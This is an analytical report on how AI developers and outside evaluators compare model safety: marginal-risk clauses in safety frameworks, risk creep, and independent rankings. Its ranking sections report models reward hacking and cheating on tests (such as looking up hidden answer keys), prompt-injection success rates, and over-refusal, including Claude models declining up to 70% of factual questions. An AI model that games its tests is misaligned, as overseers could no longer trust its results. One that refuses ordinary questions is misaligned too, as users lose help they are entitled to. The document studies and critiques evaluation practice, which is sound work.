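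This has already complicated a capability comparison. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the organisers excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Depending on how hard those tasks were, excluding 7% of the test could shift the gap by several points, which is the same order of magnitude as Astra's lead. The two models also ran at different effort levels, Fable at its maximum and Astra at "xhigh". If "xhigh" is below Astra's maximum, the lead in score is more impressive but the cost comparison is less so, because Astra might have cost more at full effort and Fable less at a lower one.

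Terms of use are another obstacle. AI companies forbid customers to ask for help with weapons, hacking and fraud. Tests of harmful requests consist of such questions, so a developer that sent them to a rival in bulk could lose its account. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to stop others from training models on their models' answers without permission, and they might mistake thousands of automated questions from a competitor for an attempt to do that.

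Developers also have commercial reasons not to test rivals' models. Publishing a loss would promote the rival, and a developer that won would face a dispute over the test settings. Yet these comparisons would be useful to others besides customers, since some developers' policies let them relax their own safeguards when a rival's are weaker. They are also feasible when both developers agree. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results.

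Even a fair comparison with rivals would depend on the quality of the tests. Anthropic published advice on designing them in November 2026. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, contrasts that advice with the fact that most testing still takes place inside the companies. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Anthropic's example is a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score very well on a test that counts refusals, beating any rival that tried to help, but it would fail a user in crisis.

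Outside testers with access to several developers' models can make comparisons that the developers avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills at the frontier, which compares the model with the best from any developer. Irregular, a security company, compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and saw no improvement. Both findings can be right if GPT-6 Astra was already at the frontier and no other model has overtaken it.

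## When a rival's weaker safeguards justify relaxing one's own

Several AI developers' safety frameworks allow them to use weaker safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The developers reason that a terrorist who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from a second one. A badly chosen comparator in a safety framework can therefore change what the company does, while one in a system card misleads readers.

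### Marginal risk and its baselines

The argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − total risk in the baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, consider this a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate total risk with much confidence, while a difference between two situations is easier to test. But the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose a new model gives an untrained person a 10% chance of completing some dangerous task:

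| Baseline | Chance of success in the baseline (%) | Marginal risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 2 | 8 |
| The best models of 2023 | 3 | 7 |
| The company's previous model | 8 | 2 |
| A rival's model | 9 | 1 |

The figures are invented. Total risk is 10% in every row, but a company that accepts up to 2 percentage points of marginal risk could release the model only under the last two baselines.

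*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Some give a date. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses looser wording. It reserves safety frameworks for models that are more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools", and an existing tool could be a search engine or a rival's latest model.

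### What the frameworks allow

In October 2025 Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The wording for the last four companies in the table comes from quotations in Williams and colleagues, and any of those companies may have changed it since.

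| Company | Version | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | The strictest commitments depend on what competitors have and do |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Security may be lower if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
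| Microsoft | February 2025 | Assessors consider the help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | A model must give material help beyond public research or existing tools |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed version 3.0 of Google's framework and version 1.1 of Meta's.

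Anthropic's position has moved the furthest. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. This was an exception to a firm commitment, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

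Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed both the exception and the firm rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version on the company's policy page in mid-November, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. It does not commit to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own.

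Anthropic makes firmer promises in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does. Because the evidence has to cover all of them, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to delay. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any other situation and would strongly consider doing so.

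OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old one but has more conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at High or Critical, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it does.

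OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in its ordinary decisions. When its safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other developers' safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

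Google DeepMind made one change in the opposite direction when, in September 2025, it removed a sentence it had written in February. The sentence said that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind kept the argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the comparison comes earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Suppose two companies both use Meta's definition and release equally capable models in the same week, either of which would let a terrorist carry out an attack. Neither model meets the critical threshold, because the attack could be carried out with the other one. The companies also don't have to announce that they have relaxed any safeguards, because their own rules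 never required them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

An AI developer that relied on a rival's failings might not escape liability, because courts in some jurisdictions would reject a similar defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there, but those courts would hold every mine liable.

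### Judging a rival's model from outside

A company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds needs three premises:

1. The rival's model is at least as capable of causing the harm.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Matching them would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Assessing a rival's model is harder than assessing one's own, which is already difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on system cards and press releases, which may be exaggerated and are based on different tests. Even the same model can score very differently on the same test, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Companies can test models jointly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but this requires the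 rival's consent, which a careless developer may be the least likely to give.

The more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrongly judged dangerous. Suppose five rivals all have models below a danger threshold, and an outside assessment of each has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it above. If the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one rival will seem to have crossed the threshold. A company needs only one such rival to satisfy the capability premise, just as a fund needs only one weak index to compare itself with.

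Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't tell from a model's answers, for example, what its developer removed from the training data. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so the lack of a familiar filter is weak evidence that a company's safeguards are worse. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, and that bias and competitive pressure may lead them to underrate those of other companies.

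Both premises are easier to check for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, test it and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that such a model adds little risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but it finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with that baseline. It proposes the strictest checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and light checks for those well below them.

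One weakness of that proposal is that an open-weight model moves into a lighter category as the best closed models improve, even though its dangerous skill and total risk are unchanged. An open-weight model can also still add risk when it is only as capable as a closed one, because a closed model's developer can block dangerous requests and ban users, which nobody can do once a model is on a stranger's computer.

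### How matching a rival can add risk

Copying a rival's weaker safeguards can increase the total risk even if the rival's model is equally capable. The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when someone intent on misuse knows which model is most helpful and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt that this describes every attacker. Some won't know that the rival's model can help them, especially if nobody has published its dangerous capabilities. Others may already use the better-known product, or lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. Williams and colleagues do accept that switching is probably easy in most cases.

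They think, however, that a second unprotected model would probably give attackers some extra benefit. For example, a harmful project might have six steps, with one model good at the first four and the other at the last four. Both models would score 4 out of 6, so a company comparing only scores would conclude that its own model adds nothing. But an attacker with both models could complete all six steps.

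For accidents, the number of users matters more than the choice of model. People who ask a chatbot for health advice, or talk to it while suicidal, aren't searching the market for the least protected one. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and causes 2 serious incidents per million users a year, while a larger company has 90 million users and, thanks to better safeguards, causes 0.2 per million:

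| | Rival's incidents | Larger company's incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company keeps its safeguards | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Larger company matches the rival | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The larger company would have no more incidents per user than its rival, but the total number of incidents would be more than five times as high. A small firm's weak safeguards are therefore a poor reason for a large firm to relax its own.

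The argument is weakest for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because each dangerous model adds to the total risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second model could double that risk. If the chances are independent, two such models create a 1.99% chance of at least one event, and ten create a 9.6% chance. The risk could rise faster if the models interact, for instance by exchanging code.

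If applied strictly, OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully would rule out relaxing safeguards in many of these cases. How strict the condition is depends on how "meaningfully" is defined, and Williams and colleagues find no definition.

### How small increases add up

Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, much like the small declines in system cards, if every company uses the latest model as its baseline. Suppose each release may carry 5% more risk than the last comparator, whether that is the company's own previous model or a rival's. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times the original:

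| Releases | Risk compared with the start | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 63% |
| 15 | 2.08 | 108% |

At the pace of OpenAI's main releases in the second half of 2026, roughly one every two months, ten releases would take less than two years. With a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, the same 5% allowance would permanently limit the total increase to 5%.

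The Frontier Model Forum has called this problem "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. They also describe a faster decline, in which one developer drops its safeguards and the others immediately follow to avoid losing business. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and likewise warns that this could weaken standards across developers.

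OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race, and it would work if every developer made the same promise and could measure safeguards exactly. If company A stands at 80 on a scale of protection and company B at 60, A may drop to 61, but B can't drop because nobody is below it. But if A wrongly estimates B at 55 and drops to 56, B may then drop to 57. Each further underestimate would allow another step down. A developer that has made no promise can also drop below the others whenever it likes, and they may follow it to just above its new level.

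### The developers' defence

Anthropic presents its change of policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The argument has some merit. A company with few users can't protect many people, and a conditional promise that it keeps may be more useful than an unconditional one that it breaks under pressure. But the argument justifies staying in business more readily than it justifies any particular cut in safeguards, since keeping a filter against requests for weapons, for example, may do very little harm to a company's position.

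Anthropic also sets conditions on this kind of reasoning. If it judges the total risk from the industry's AI systems to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the policy, must approve the report.

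These improve on the bare clause because readers can see the comparison set and challenge it, but the company's own governing bodies still make the decision. Outside review of the report is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating research and the public version omits important information.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company introduced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Critics focused on the sentence "we may adjust our requirements" in the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The next sentence lists the conditions for doing so, so quoting the first alone makes the policy look laxer than it is.

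A company that has such a clause may not have used it. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's recent changes have mostly made its policies stricter. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and applying tougher safeguards (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it wrote that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now required stronger evidence of safe behaviour during training, even though this slowed its releases.

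### Safe references in transport and in the EU's code

Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. Under a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, the French initials for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If each new railway meets that test, the risk can't creep upwards, because the permitted increase is zero instead of 5%. GAMAB also compares new systems with a good example, whereas OpenAI's clause uses a rival with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

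They find a closer parallel in biosecurity research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, and people sometimes reason this way about new projects. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, so a regulator can monitor the total risk as well as each addition to it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also allows comparisons with other models but restricts the choice. Under its chapter on safety and security, a "safe reference model" for a particular risk must meet three conditions:

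- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer relying on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it opens no materially different route to the harm, scores no higher on relevant capability tests, and has no known difference expected to increase the risk. Its developer can skip some of the usual work, including evaluation by independent outsiders. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which is based mainly on the code, has a separate section for such models.

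A rival's dangerous and poorly protected model would fail these conditions because its risk would not be acceptable, and an outsider would seldom know enough about a closed model to use it as a reference. In practice, developers will often compare a new model with their own earlier one. The conditions are weakest for models released before the code, which can qualify without having passed its assessment as long as nobody has good grounds to doubt them.

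The code is more lenient about security, which here means preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy of it. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing developers to measure security risk relative to open-weight models, but find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risk. Treating the two differently makes sense because guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model, whereas safeguards on a chatbot still protect the people who use it.

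## Independent safety rankings of AI models

Outside evaluators can provide the comparison with rivals that system cards leave out by running several developers' models through the same tests. Like the developers, they have to choose which models to include, what to test and which settings to use.

Developers' own results don't provide a safety ranking of AI models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who published safety results mostly used a narrow set of tests that other developers didn't use. It cites a review of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024.

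This section describes four comparisons. Two appeared in December 2026. One is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the other is an index that *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces. The latter is from Artificial Analysis, which is better known for ranking models on capability. The third is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies and was last updated in July. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

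| Comparison | What it compares | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 78 model releases, not all on every test | A separate rate for each of 17 benchmarks |
| Artificial Analysis | 56 models | One score from five tests of refusal |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Grades from seven experts, on 37 indicators |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other's models | Each company's own safety tests |

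### Which model represents the company

Gray Swan's researchers write their own benchmarks and keep the questions private so they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The score is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report, and the others come from the tracker's page.

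| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Google scores 43 points better than xAI if Neon represents it, but 12 points worse if Gemini 3.8 Flash does. Someone could truthfully write that Google's model cheats nearly eighty times as often as OpenAI's, or ten times as often, depending on which Google model they chose. The tracker avoids this problem by reporting results for models, which suits customers who have to choose one. The problem arises when a headline presents those results as comparisons of companies.

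OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's reward hacking ranking, and the first four were all OpenAI's, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. That is a strong result, but counting places can also mislead, because a developer can fill several of them with closely related models. Gray Swan had also tested only 20 models for reward hacking, compared with 54 for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A few very high reward hacking rates pull the mean well above the median, so a claim to be "better than average" would mean little.

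A Google model did worst on reward hacking, but another, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on indirect prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These rates depend on the number of attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack. Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological tests per single attempt, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical misuse isn't comparable to Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection, although it looks better. On the same assumption, someone who tried 15 times at 1.4% per attempt would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because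 attackers learn and some requests are harder than others, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

A second outside test gives a partial check on the reward-hacking results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench to measure how often models take shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. The rate was 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Both tests put Opus 5.5 far ahead of Grok and at least some Gemini models.

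They seem to disagree about OpenAI. IT Brew gives no figure for OpenAI's models, but if Muse Spark came second with 39%, any OpenAI model in the test must have cheated at least that often. The cause could be an older OpenAI model or a different kind of task. Instructions may also matter. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A ranking made without such an instruction may therefore not hold for a customer who uses one.

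### Testing the service or the bare model

Artificial Analysis has a narrower score, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals.

The weight given to each measure can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 98%. With equal weights, B wins by 95 to 89. With 80% of the weight on refusing harmful requests, A wins by 94.4 to 93.2. They tie at 75%. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted for its index, instead ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and shows the rate of needless refusals in brackets alongside, for readers who care more about that.

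Artificial Analysis's most debatable choice is to test models under different settings. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers have installed, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. These settings are right for its aim, which is to simulate what a motivated attacker would encounter. An attacker can't remove the filters from OpenAI's service and wouldn't add filters to a downloaded model.

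Independent rankings may also be useful to customers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, argues that a company that hosts an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

But Artificial Analysis also wants the index to help people choose models for their own uses, and many organisations that install an open-weight model would add a filter. Imagine two identical models that each refuse 85% of harmful requests unaided. One is available only through a service whose filter catches 80% of the harmful requests that the model would have answered, so its refusal rate is 97%, while the open-weight model's is 85%. A reader would conclude that the closed model was safer, although the whole 12-point gap comes from the filter. ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem with the test harness rather than safeguards.

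The choice can also make open-weight models look safer than they are. A motivated attacker could retrain one so that it stopped refusing, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released. For such an attacker, even 85% is too high. Artificial Analysis also charts open-weight models separately, which makes comparisons among them fair. A further result with the same standard filter on every open-weight model would help buyers a good deal in comparing them with other models.

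In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their external safeguards for tests of each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Which company ranked higher therefore depended on which OpenAI model was used in the comparison.

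In OpenAI's test of factual errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Claude therefore comes out ahead when wrong answers are counted, but might not if correct answers were counted instead. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better. A developer knows how to get good behaviour out of its own model, so it may have an advantage even when the prompts are identical.

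### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their models' answers. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. Reviewers graded the domains they knew about, on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, on the US scale where an A is 4.0:

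| Company | Score | Current harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers graded companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, so Anthropic ranked first with only a C+. A company's rank can also change while its grade stays the same. In the previous edition, Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade of eight companies, a D-. It still has a D- but now ranks sixth of nine, because DeepSeek and xAI fell to an F.

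The institute chose the companies mainly by their models' capability on a public leaderboard in April, and required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Since the rule ignores safety results, the set is neutral in the sense used here, but it still affects how readers interpret the ranking. The institute remarks on the "European dissonance" of a continent that leads on regulation and whose top AI company, Mistral, came last. But Mistral is the only European company among the nine prominent developers in the index, and dozens of smaller firms outside it might have scored lower.

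Each domain counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta on current harms, the domain with the safety benchmarks and recorded incidents, but they rank below it overall, largely because they publish less about their governance and risk assessment.

The index's main limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies on what companies disclose and can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered are the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering also gives the reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

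Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company can reject the ban and still run careful tests, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. As one of 37 indicators, it can't change a grade much, though its influence depends on the weights the reviewers set.

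### Missing results and the count of Chinese disclosures

The institute chose one flagship model per company for its benchmark tables and took the scores from existing leaderboards. Meta has no score in any of the four tables because none was available for its model, Muse Spark. The tables use Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, although the company already had a more capable model, Mythos, under restricted access.

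Smaller gaps in the data can also change the order without readers noticing. Google's average on HELM Safety is 0.87 out of 1, level with xAI's. But Google's model scored 0.00 on one of the five parts, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and the average is correct only if that score is left out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, just above Mistral's 0.67. Guessing would have produced a higher score than zero, so the zero probably reflects a technical failure, and leaving it out may well be correct. But the table should include a note about the omission, because every other company's average uses all five parts.

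On a six-part set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, where lower scores are better, Alibaba averages 56.3 over five parts and DeepSeek averages 60.2 over all six. Alibaba has no score for resistance to attacks on AI agents, on which DeepSeek scored 90.9 and Z.ai 75.8. Any score above about 80 on that part would have put Alibaba behind DeepSeek.

Some AI companies publish safety results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that it found published safety results for only 31 specific, named models (3.6%), and that nine of these (1.1% of all the models) had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis didn't count general claims that a model had been through safety training. The companies may have run tests without publishing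 the results. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly govern applications and don't require developers to publish assessments of a model's capabilities.

SemiAnalysis gives no figure for US developers to compare with the 3.6% for Chinese developers. Comparing the 3.6% with the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for major launches would be wrong, because the Chinese count includes every release, about 95 per company. A fair comparison would count every US release since 2021 under the same definition, including small and specialised models. The US share would probably still be higher, but this count does not show by how much. A separate figure for 2026 would also help, as few developers anywhere published such results in 2021.

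A low rate of disclosure also does not show that the models are unsafe. In the institute's tables, Alibaba's model has the highest average on HELM Safety (0.98) and Z.ai's has the highest on AIR-Bench (0.94), which tests whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies forbid. Both tests mostly measure whether models refuse bad requests, so they provide little evidence of how the same models would behave as agents. Alibaba's is the one result missing for agent behavior.

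### Who pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators need access, and often money, from the companies they judge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules. The Future of Life Institute found that payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limits the independence of external testing before release.

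Gray Swan has an especially strong potential conflict of interest. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An OpenAI model came first on reward hacking. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't appear to favour its clients in general, because Google and xAI, which are also clients, had the two worst rates in the table above. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, but its Nemotron model came last on prompt injection.

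Developers hire Gray Swan to find weaknesses in their models before release, so its clients' models may have been more exposed to its style of attack than other models. Keeping the test questions private reduces any resulting advantage but doesn't remove it.

Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks on AI models, so alarming results are good for its business. The tracker's changelog for 2 December lists prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name the company uses for models it has hardened. If the hardened version does much better than Nvidia's original, the result may be accurate, but Gray Swan will have written the test, run it and supplied one of the models being compared. An outside laboratory should repeat the comparison before anyone buys the hardened version because of it.

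The two December rankings aren't fully independent of each other either. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan and Fortress's maker, Scale. Several partners develop their own models. Artificial Analysis says industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and the first version covers those almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and postpones deception and sycophancy.

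Starting with the clearest harms is sensible and makes the scores easier to defend, but it means a model could rank first while flattering its users and cheating on its tasks. If partners can help decide what the index measures, they have little need to influence any single score.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a different conflict of interest in 2025, because each was testing a direct competitor's models. Both also knew that they were about to publish results on each other's models, which gave them a reason to be fair and perhaps a reason to be lenient.

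## How outsiders can test a comparison

An outsider can often learn more about a comparison by redoing it than by finding out who paid for it, which doesn't settle whether the comparison is fair. Redoing it shows how unusual the published comparison is among those the company could have made, but seldom why the company chose it. The method is much the same for share returns, injury rates and AI test scores.

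### The five steps

1. Restate the claim so that it names the result, the comparison set, the measure, the period and the kind of average.
2. List every defensible comparison set, with the rule behind each, before looking at any results.
3. Calculate the claim under each set.
4. Find where the published version falls among them.
5. Check whether the set, the measure or the starting year has changed since the last report, and recalculate with the old ones.

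Suppose the company in the six-peer example announces that it "outperformed its peers". It means that its 8% return for the year was 3.33 percentage points above the mean return of three companies it selected, which returned 2%, 5% and 7%. It could have selected 20 different groups of three from the six peers. Its return is below the mean of 14 of those groups, and the group it published gives it the largest lead.

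Suppose that last year's report named the peers that have since returned 5%, 10% and 13%. The company would be 1.33 points behind the average of that list this year, so the new list improved its relative result by 4.67 points. A company may have a good reason for such a change, but knowing the size of the effect lets a reader judge how strong that reason needs to be.

Listing the possible comparison sets before seeing the results is the hardest part, because an outsider usually sees the company's headline claim first. It helps to start with the company's own criteria and include everyone who meets them. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) praise researchers who tested a slow algorithm on 17 datasets from a public archive and explained that they had picked ones with relatively few cases. A reader can check that explanation by looking for equally small datasets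 that the researchers left out.

Outsiders can also choose benchmarks by a mechanical rule. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the main results tables from the launch reports of five AI models and kept every benchmark that at least two of the reports named. This rule ignores the scores, so it is neutral in the sense used here. But it selects only from tests that developers chose to feature, so it would also miss any test that they all avoid because it makes their models look bad.

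Outsiders can also pre-register their list by filing it publicly before the analysis, so that nobody can suspect them of adjusting it later. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that AI developers similarly publish in advance which test results would signal a substantial increase in a model's risk. Developers could still revise their interpretation as they learned more.

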